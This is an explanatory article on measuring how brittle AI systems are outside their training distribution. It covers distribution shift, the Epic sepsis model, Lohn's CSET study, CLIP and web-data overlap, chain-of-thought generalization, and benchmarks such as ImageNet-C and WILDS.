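# Estimating how brittle AI systems are: robustness outside the training distribution, and human reliability as the yardstick

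## What brittleness means

An AI system is brittle if it works well within some range of inputs and fails readily outside that range. Brittleness matters most in machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from examples. In conventional braking software, an engineer writes down how the car responds to each radar reading, and a colleague can review the code. Nobody writes such rules for a learned system, so testers can't look up where its competence ends and have to estimate it. They usually judge the estimate against a person doing the same job, who also makes mistakes.

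American hospitals ran into the problem with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside validations, which covered 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65, with single sites between 0.54 and 0.72. In one of those validations, at the University of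 Michigan, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases at the chosen alert threshold, and about one alert in eight was correct.

Not all of that gap is brittleness. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list poor generalization to new hospitals among the likely causes, along with two faults of design and measurement. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who orders them often already suspects infection, and some comparisons relied on outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria. Such faults can make a model look better in its maker's tests than it really was. When the same team ran the original model at four health systems, it scored from 0.65 to 0.84, and at one of them it did slightly better than its maker had reported. A model's brittleness always depends on the place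 and population in which it is used. Epic's second version, which each site tunes on its own records, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the same patients, but it also uses a different algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the local data. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

### Two claims in one word

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) separates two claims made by calling a component brittle, that it performs very well within some bounds and that it breaks easily beyond them. Either claim can be false of a given system.

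The best image classifiers of 2020 ranked the correct label first for somewhat under 90% of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard test collection, and among their top five guesses for somewhat under 99%. Conditions were ideal, since the photographs came from the same collection as the training examples. Even so, more than one error in a hundred is orders of magnitude worse than what certifiers usually accept in safety-critical equipment. Lohn also grants that the same classifiers already outperformed people on ImageNet. Whether a system "performs very well" within its training distribution therefore depends on whether it is compared with people or with engineering standards, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

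To test how readily image classifiers break, Lohn blurred, darkened, covered and added noise to a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten steps of increasing strength, then ran five standard networks on them. Accuracy usually fell gradually instead of collapsing. A system that degrades gradually is not brittle in the strict sense, though it may still be too unreliable to use.

### Distributions and the ways they shift

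For a learned system, the natural candidate for the bounds is the training distribution, which is the process that produced the training examples, treated as a probability distribution. Inputs from that process are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The standard way to test a model is to score it on a randomly chosen part of the collected data that was held out of training. Because that part comes from the same pool as the training data, the score measures only in-distribution performance.

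Write *x* for an input (a photograph, a patient's record) and *y* for its correct answer. Their joint probability splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

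In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the members of each class look the same. For example, sepsis occurred in 2.2% of hospital encounters at one health system that Wong and colleagues studied and in 7.1% at another. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases at both and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. About 31% of its alerts would be correct at the system with more sepsis and about 12% at the other, even though its error rates for patients with and without sepsis are the same at both.

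Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the right answer for a given input changes. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, the same record can count as a case under one definition but not the other. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* notes that this is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the link from input to answer is what a supervised model is trained to learn.

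Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. At night, for example, a street is darker and also has fewer pedestrians. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different remedies. A new alert threshold may be enough for label shift, while concept shift calls for new labels.

### Faults that resemble brittleness

Low capability is the property most easily confused with brittleness. A model that gets 60% right on familiar inputs and 57% on unfamiliar ones keeps 95% of its accuracy, while a model that drops from 95% to 76% keeps 80%. The second model is more brittle, but it is still the better choice on unfamiliar inputs. Showing both facts requires reporting the drop and the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

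Inconsistency between runs is also distinct from brittleness. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different tries. A system that succeeds on 80% of tries at every task, familiar or strange, is inconsistent but not brittle. An image classifier with no randomness can be brittle yet consistent, misreading the same night scene every time.

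Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual share of correct answers. It is distinct from accuracy, so even a model that is mostly wrong can be well calibrated. Brittleness does more harm when a model is badly calibrated, because the model can fail on strange inputs without the drop in confidence that would give a person or a backup the chance to take over.

### Five measurements, and a warning about them

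The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that these definitions leave open what "as required" means and which circumstances count. CSET funded a Stanford team to quantify these concepts. The resulting paper, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), scores five properties, which CSET illustrates with a model that looks for tumours in medical images.

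| Property | Tumour example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution performance | Images from the same sensor as the training images | Accuracy |
| Near-distribution performance | Images from another hospital or sensor maker | Accuracy on shifted data divided by in-distribution accuracy |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Flagging a type of tumour absent from the training data | AUROC for telling strange inputs from familiar ones |
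| Calibration | Of images rated below 1% likely to show a tumour, fewer than 1% do | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, rescaled so that higher is better |
| Adversarial robustness | An image that someone altered to fool the model | Accuracy under attack divided by in-distribution accuracy |

The out-of-distribution row measures whether the model detects a strange input, not how often it gets such an input right. Detection is enough where the system can stop or hand over control. It isn't enough in Lohn's example of a car without a steering wheel whose only passenger is asleep, because the car still has to either swerve or hold its course.

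Corso and colleagues measured more than 500 models on three tasks: recognizing animal species in camera-trap photographs, finding breast cancer in tissue slides, and classifying land use from satellite images. They found that models that scored well on one property mostly did not score well on the others. For most pairs of properties, R² (the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other accounts for) was below 0.2. CSET warns that if improving one measured property usually leaves the other measured ones unchanged, it may also leave unmeasured ones unchanged. Performance in real use is usually unmeasured, so a developer could improve every score on a reliability checklist without making the product more reliable.

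The warning is sound, but the statistics behind it need careful interpretation. Before computing the correlations, the team sorted the models into seven families by training method and subtracted each family's average. This removes any gain that a whole family shares across several properties. Some of these gains were measurable. Fine-tuning large pre-trained models (taking a model that has already learned from a broad collection and adjusting it to the task) raised the average of the five scores by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and combining several models raised it by about 0.12. So some methods do improve several properties at once, but choosing the model that scores best on one property within a family does little for the others. The study also covers only image classification, with models from 2023 or earlier, so it doesn't show whether the five properties are as weakly correlated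 in today's general-purpose systems.

### Failures per use, failures per hour, and nines

Engineers state failure rates per use or per hour. A rate per use suits equipment that acts on request, such as a program that reads one scan when a doctor submits it, while a rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously. Multiplying the rate per use by the number of uses in an hour gives the rate per hour.

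A system that makes many decisions an hour needs a very low error rate per decision. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. To keep it to one error in a thousand hours, which Lohn gives as roughly the loosest level with a numerical target in aviation, the probability of error per classification must be at most 0.001 / 36,000, or about 3 in 100 million, which is an accuracy of 0.99999997. This calculation is strict because it counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system, while a well-designed vehicle can compare successive frames or consult a second sensor.

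People often count such accuracies in nines. Two nines is 99%, three nines is 99.9%, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. The camera system needs a little over seven nines, while an image classifier with 98% accuracy has fewer than two.

### Adding up over kinds of input

A single failure rate, however many nines it has, is an average over everything that comes in. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, write the average out. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often inputs from each cell occur and how often the system fails there, and add up:

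total failure rate = sum over input types of (frequency × failure rate on that type)

Software engineers call the set of frequencies the operational profile. Here is an invented system with three types of input:

| Inputs | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| Near the familiar | 0.9% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Far from the familiar | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% |
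| All | 100% | | 0.194% |

The system fails on about 0.19% of inputs, and half of those failures come from the 1% of inputs that are far from its training data. A test that used only familiar inputs would show a failure rate of 0.1% and miss the failures on far inputs. If engineers fixed every failure on familiar inputs, the system would still fail on 0.095% of all inputs. If far inputs became ten times as common and replaced familiar ones, the overall failure rate would rise to about 0.64% without any change to the system.

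To estimate brittleness, we need to know how often unusual inputs occur and how well the system handles them, and both are hardest to determine for the most unusual inputs. Zhao and colleagues ran into this difficulty on a toy problem, where the inputs were points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated the frequencies from the available data, but conceded that developers usually collect balanced training data, which does not match real use. Many cells held no data, so the right answer there was unknown, and the method fell back on a vote among the model's own predictions. That vote is a weak basis for judging the model in the region where brittleness would show. Lohn suggests a cruder and perhaps more practical approach, in which certifiers could sort conditions into a few levels, from in-distribution to very far out of distribution, judge how often each will occur, and set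 a required performance for each.

The two columns also correspond to two kinds of repair. In spring 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because their software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). By the company's own data, from 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. A fault that appears only on flooded roads can go unnoticed in such an average for a long time. Waymo tightened its weather limits, which makes the dangerous input rarer, and began work on further software safeguards, which would lower the failure rate when a car does meet standing water. If the same cars moved to a city with more floods, the frequencies would have to be estimated again, even if the software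 stayed the same.

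## What counts as outside the training distribution

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to particular training data. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, those data were about 1.28 million images, mostly photographs, which researchers could download and inspect. Drawings were rare among them, so test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of the same kinds of object) and ImageNet-R (paintings, graphics and other renditions) were clearly outside the training distribution.

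What counts as outside the training distribution depends on the model's training data, and it became much less clear when developers began to train on large parts of the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images and did far better on sketches than ImageNet models had. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched for near-duplicates of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size that others have used to train open versions of CLIP. It found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. The pattern reversed for ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, of which 0.14% had near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

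"Out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous when a model is trained in stages, because data missing from one stage may have appeared in an earlier one. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes small models trained on 67 million samples and then fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. The data it labels out-of-distribution is of a kind left out of the fine-tuning examples but included in the first stage. Good performance on that data may therefore show that a model kept something it had learned earlier.

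### Three ways to measure distance

Lohn lists several common measures of how far new data lie from old. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which runs from a single input *x* to the centre of the training data:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the training inputs, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The measure works well when the training data form one rounded cluster. Suppose instead that half the training images were taken at noon, with a brightness near 200, and half at midnight, with a brightness near 20. The average is 110, so an image taken at dusk with a brightness of 110 has a distance of zero, even though the training set contains nothing like it.

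The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two whole distributions. With P for the inputs in use and Q for the training inputs, it is

D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new inputs from the training distribution is zero when the two distributions are the same. If a model trained half on day images and half on night images is then used only by day, the divergence is 1 bit, although the change may do no harm. If any of the new inputs had zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite, whether they show a slightly foggy street or pure static. Calculating the divergence requires the probability of each input, which is very hard to estimate for something as complex as a photograph.

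Both measures depend on the features that go into them, and raw pixels are a poor choice. Moving a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Researchers therefore often compare learned features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from its inputs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took features from a CLIP model and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. This similarity predicted accuracy well. A model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when it was close to 1. But two images count as close whenever the network computes nearly the same features for them, even if the difference between them matters for the task.

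### From distance to error

A distance does not by itself tell us how many errors to expect. Ben-David and colleagues connected the two in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), for classifiers that choose between two answers. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learning method could produce, S the source (the training distribution) and T the target (the distribution in use). For every classifier h in H:

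error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Testers can estimate the error on S from labelled data held out of training. The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often a pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. If two classifiers agree on every daytime image but disagree on a third of night images, testers cannot tell from the daytime data which one to trust at night, and the term is at least one third. Testers can estimate the term using unlabelled inputs from both distributions.

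The last term, λ, is the error of the best single classifier on both distributions, meaning the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one member of H achieves. Call that classifier h\*. The bound follows in three steps:

1. On T, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree.
2. Their disagreement on T exceeds their disagreement on S by at most ½ d(S, T).
3. On S, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

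Adding these up leaves the source error of h, the divergence term, and the two errors of h\*, which together are λ.

Checking λ requires labels from the target, because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target. Two hospitals could have identical patient records but define sepsis differently. The source error and the divergence would be the same for both and only λ would differ, yet a model could do well at one and badly at the other. Methods that work without target labels therefore have to assume something about λ. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which ranks image models by their expected accuracy on unseen data, assumes that no concept shift occurs and lists concept shift among the cases in which its method fails.

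The bound is also loose for large neural networks. If source and target images are easy to tell apart, a flexible enough H contains two classifiers that agree on nearly all of S and disagree on nearly all of T. The divergence term is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% even for a model that works well. The bound is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating an error rate.

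### Test-like images in CLIP's training data

Neither distances nor bounds settle how far CLIP generalizes, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of changing its training data. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet training image. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining images classified 44.78% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.21% without the deletions. The team would have expected about 14%, based on how ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs usually perform. They concluded that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

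That conclusion depended on looking for similar images one at a time. If a test set contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar dog sketches but leaves sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) instead removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. About 11 million renditions remained even after the 2023 team had pruned against six test sets at once. The new team then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had confidently marked as natural, and compared it with models trained on mixed sets of the same size.

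| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than with the random sample. The relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on the supposedly unfamiliar style. Photographs still helped a little, since models that started with more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

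The experiment still relies on people to decide where a style begins and ends. The 2023 team had declined to do this, asking whether a tattoo, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph, should count as a sketch. The 2024 team sorted images mainly by texture and put doubtful ones in an ambiguous group. At their strictest setting, that group contained about 64% of LAION, so most of this web collection could not be clearly classified even by a fairly simple distinction.

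### Text, and models with known training data

Text raises the same problem. The simplest check is to search for long runs of words that a test question shares with the training corpus. This finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations, and it does not show whether the corpus contains many other questions of the same type. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) cites earlier work that found severe overlap between training data and two standard programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval. Test writers can avoid copies by using problems published after a model's training data ends or by altering known questions, but a new problem may still closely resemble thousands of old ones. Outsiders usually cannot tell how closely, because the developers of leading models rarely release their training data.

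One way around this is to train small models from scratch on artificial data. Voigt and colleagues generated about 7 million short arithmetic programs and trained models to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by the structure of the code and by the shape of the curve it computes. For each measure, they trained models on programs from the 80% nearest the centre, then tested them on programs from that region and from the outer 20%. On programs with unfamiliar structures, the share that the models got right on the first attempt fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. On programs with unfamiliar curves, it stayed at 13.1%. Whether the models look brittle therefore depends on how the tester measures distance.

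Changing only how often each type of program occurred reduced accuracy even more. A model trained on a sample spread evenly over the curves solved 30.5% of new programs sampled in the same way, but only about 10% of programs sampled in two other ways from the same pool. A model trained on a more diverse sample had lower peak accuracy but was much less brittle, solving about 19% in all three cases.

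Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used artificial data to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their problems apply two operations in a row to a short string of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). In one experiment, the training data covered three of the four possible sequences of operations, and the test used the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy was 100% on familiar sequences and 0.01% on the new one, where the model wrote correct intermediate steps but nearly always gave the wrong final answer. The model could generally learn an unseen sequence quickly with further training, even when examples of it made up only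 about 0.015% of the data.

The team also offers a bound: the test error is at most the training error plus a multiple of the total variation distance and a term for sampling error. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. Here each case includes the answer as well as the question, so the bound has no λ, but calculating the distance requires labels. A sequence that never occurs in training has the maximum distance of 1, at which the bound allows any error rate, so the theorem is compatible with the failure but does not predict it.

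In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the model, with about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was far too small to represent real reasoning systems. He adds that shifting letters is computation, with no chance to choose between approaches or to notice a mistake and turn back. He also objects that the study has no human comparison, although people also reason badly outside their own fields. A later version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. Both fine-tuned models scored 100% on familiar sequences, but 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations.

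So scale alone does not remove the failure. The other two objections still stand, and the fine-tuning raises a new one, because training a large model on a handful of sequences until it makes no mistakes may train it to treat those sequences as the only possible ones. The results are good evidence about narrow training but weaker evidence about models trained on many operations combined in many ways.

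### New problems built from familiar steps

The letter problems are a hard case for the idea of a training distribution, because the new sequence as a whole is outside the training data even though each operation in it is familiar.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for models trained only on single steps. By applying the same learned step repeatedly, these models solved longer and newly combined problems, both on an artificial task and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Explicitly tracking the current state of the problem was crucial. The paper also proves that the error on the whole problem is at most the sum of the errors on its types of step, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much text each step takes but not on the number of steps. The sum can still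 grow. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a problem with 20 steps fails about 18% of the time.

The results may differ because of how much text the model reads at each step. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary chain-of-thought, where the model reads everything written so far, with a method that solves each part of a problem in a separate context. Separate contexts help little on problems like those in training. On unfamiliar problems, the ordinary model can fail because it has learned to rely on text outside the current part, a shortcut that stops working when that text changes. A new problem can therefore be inside the training distribution for a system that handles each part separately but outside it for one that reads the whole text, and a test on in-distribution problems would not reveal the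 difference.

### Five levels instead of one distance

Because numerical distances have these limits, Lohn's proposed rough levels are more attractive. The five levels are in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. They are modeled on the car industry's safety standard, in which engineers rate how severe a possible injury would be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how easily a driver can control it. Together, the ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are.

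A hypothetical pedestrian detector trained on clear daytime images shows how the levels might work. It is allowed to fail on at most one image in 10,000 overall, and the certifier divides those allowed failures equally among the levels.

| Level | Example | Assumed frequency | Highest allowed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Clear day | 95% | 1 in 47,500 |
| Near-distribution | Overcast day | 4% | 1 in 2,000 |
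| Somewhat OOD | Heavy rain | 0.9% | 1 in 450 |
| Far OOD | Snowstorm at night | 0.09% | 1 in 45 |
| Very far OOD | Thick smoke from a fire | 0.01% | 1 in 5 |

The requirements loosen as conditions become rarer, so a wrong frequency estimate makes them too strict or too lax. A certifier might also set stricter limits where a failure is likely to kill someone.

Applying the scheme would require frequency estimates from where the system is used and enough labelled samples at every level. Lohn suggests that artificial samples could supplement real ones. Certifiers would also have to assign conditions to levels before seeing the test results, or a developer could excuse any failure by calling the input very far OOD.

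For a model trained on the web, the hardest part of estimating brittleness is deciding which conditions fall outside the training distribution. Web collections of the kind CLIP learned from contain millions of artistic renditions, including sketches, though an expert in 2021 might reasonably have placed sketches far outside its training distribution. Testers can use distortions that are unlikely to appear online, as the LAION-C image test does, or grade conditions by how difficult people find them. The second method requires no access to the training data, but a condition that people find easy may still be new to the model.

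## How accuracy falls as inputs change

When testers know the correct answers for changed inputs, they can measure brittleness directly by comparing a model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on the changed data. They can make the changed data by distorting familiar images, or collect it from new times and places, such as a different hospital. Distortion lets them choose how strong the change is. Collected data is closer to what a system will encounter in use, but testers can't control how much it differs from the familiar data.

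### Distorted photographs: ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard collection of distorted images. It contains 75 versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions imitate electronic noise, blur, weather such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles distortions it wasn't trained on.

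Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. The scoring corrects for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption *c*, with E for the error rate and *s* for the severity:

corruption error(c) = (sum over s of the model's E) / (sum over s of AlexNet's E)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7. Its error rate on clean photographs was 23.9%, which is 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. On corrupted photographs its error rate was only 23% lower on average, ranging from 11% lower for frosted-glass blur to 43% lower for brightness.

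A second score measures only the decline in accuracy. It subtracts each model's clean error rate from its corrupted one before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. Suppose a model's error rises from 24% on clean images to an average of 60% under fog, while AlexNet's rises from 44% to 80%. The ordinary score is 60/80, or 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. The relative score is 36/36, or 100%, because both error rates rose by 36 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets, although the ResNets were much more accurate.

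Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use ImageNet-C. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 29 collections of shifted data. A good score is harder to interpret than it was in 2019, because a model trained on web images has probably seen snow, motion blur and bad compression. The test may be partly in-distribution for such a model, a problem LAION-C is meant to avoid.

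The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world. Anyone using ImageNet-C to judge a particular product would have to reweight the results by how often each corruption occurs when that product is used.

### Lohn's experiment

Lohn used finer steps in his test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, applying each of ten manipulations at ten strengths. He tested VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50 without retraining them.

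| Manipulation | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 10 pixels |
| Average blur | Window of 20 pixels |
| Motion blur | Kernel of 25 pixels |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 150 in intensity |
| Speckle noise | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Probability of 0.3 |
| Darkening | Intensity shift of 220 |
| Brightening | Intensity shift of 220 |
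| One occlusion | A patch 150 pixels on each side |
| Many occlusions | Small patches covering about the same total area |

The degradation curves, which plot accuracy against the strength of the change, differed in shape. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. For all five networks, many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area. With a single patch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, but Lohn warns that this shape is partly due to the scale. The hidden area grows with the square of the patch's side, so the halfway setting hides only a quarter of the maximum area.

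The networks also had different weaknesses. The two VGG networks were comparatively stable when images became brighter or darker, and Inception and Xception were comparatively stable under noise. Inception did poorly when brightness changed, while Xception, which has a related design, behaved more like ResNet-50. A tester therefore could not safely assume that closely related networks respond to fog in the same way.

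Lohn concluded that accuracy falls gradually, in a way "not so starkly different from humans". Most of the declines he observed were gradual, although he notes that some were more sudden. He showed none of these images to human subjects, so he did not test the comparison with humans. He acknowledges that measuring brittleness relative to people would take a large-scale human evaluation. He based the comparison on how recognizable the images look, an earlier experiment in which people beat machines on most distortions, and a test of speech recognition.

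How gradual a decline looks also depends on the scale used for the distortion. Lohn set the maximum strength of most distortions at a level that was substantial but not entirely debilitating for people. He used a milder range for speckle and salt-and-pepper noise because they affected the networks more than they affect people. Those two curves would probably have dropped more steeply if he had applied the human standard to them as well.

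### Smooth averages and sudden failures

A smooth curve averaged over 1,000 photographs is compatible with an abrupt failure on every one of them. A classifier with no randomness gives one answer to an image, and that answer is either right or wrong. As the distortion grows, the answer changes at some particular strength. Here are five invented photographs, each with its own threshold:

| Photograph | Strength 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
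|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant bird | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Cat behind a fence | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Bicycle | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Teapot | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Dog filling the frame | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

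Accuracy falls by a steady 20 points per step, although no photograph degrades steadily. If T is the strength at which a given image fails, then

accuracy at strength s = share of images with T > s

The slope of the curve therefore shows how widely the thresholds are spread. If all five photographs failed at strength 3, the curve would stay at 100% through strength 2 and then drop to zero, even though each failure would be as abrupt as before. Some of the spread comes from the images rather than the network. Lohn points out that the dog in his example image fills the frame, and that a patch could cover a smaller dog completely.

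The average is the right measure for a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users, but it can mislead for a camera fixed above one crossing. Successive frames from that camera show nearly the same scene, so their thresholds are probably close together. As fog thickens, the system could go from almost always right to almost always wrong within a small change in visibility, even though its published curve is smooth. Lohn's result rules out a single strength at which all inputs fail at once, but not a sudden drop in accuracy on a group of similar images.

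Unlike in the table, a real network's answer can turn wrong and then right again as the input changes. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second collection, ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for instance by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different answers. If the answer changes three times over 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. (For noise, which does not build up from frame to frame, each frame is compared with the clean image instead.) The networks of the time were surprisingly unstable. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that stability on these sequences and accuracy on ImageNet-C were distinct properties, so a network whose accuracy falls gradually can still change its answers often between similar images.

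Testers could report both with little extra work. Anyone who has run an experiment like Lohn's already knows the strength at which the answer for each photograph first went wrong, and could publish the spread of those thresholds for each kind of scene. Testers should do the same for people, whose average curves can also hide thresholds.

### Rebuilt test sets and new hospitals

Even a very small natural change in the inputs can lower accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, following the original collection process as closely as they could. The new set, ImageNet-V2, comes in three versions of 10,000 images each. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that small differences in the process were enough to change accuracy substantially on this and similar reconstructions.

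Models may score lower on a reconstructed test set because they had adapted to quirks of the original collection, or because the new images are harder. Miller and colleagues separated these explanations using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and its reconstruction, CIFAR-10.2. They tested models on both sets that had been trained on ImageNet and not on CIFAR-10, so the models could not have adapted to CIFAR-10's quirks. These models still did worse on the reconstruction, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, so both explanations are partly right. The new images seem to be harder only for machines, since people do about equally well on both sets.

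WILDS, a suite released in 2021, collects larger shifts from real applications. It has 10 datasets, four of which show its range:

| Dataset | Task | Change between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations |
| FMoW | Classify satellite images | From 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, scored on the worst region |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in patches of tissue | A new hospital |
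| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Demographic groups |

According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the WILDS benchmark showed that methods that excelled on synthetic shifts still lost substantial accuracy on natural ones. A model's success on ImageNet-C, which uses synthetic corruptions, is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be on data from a new hospital.

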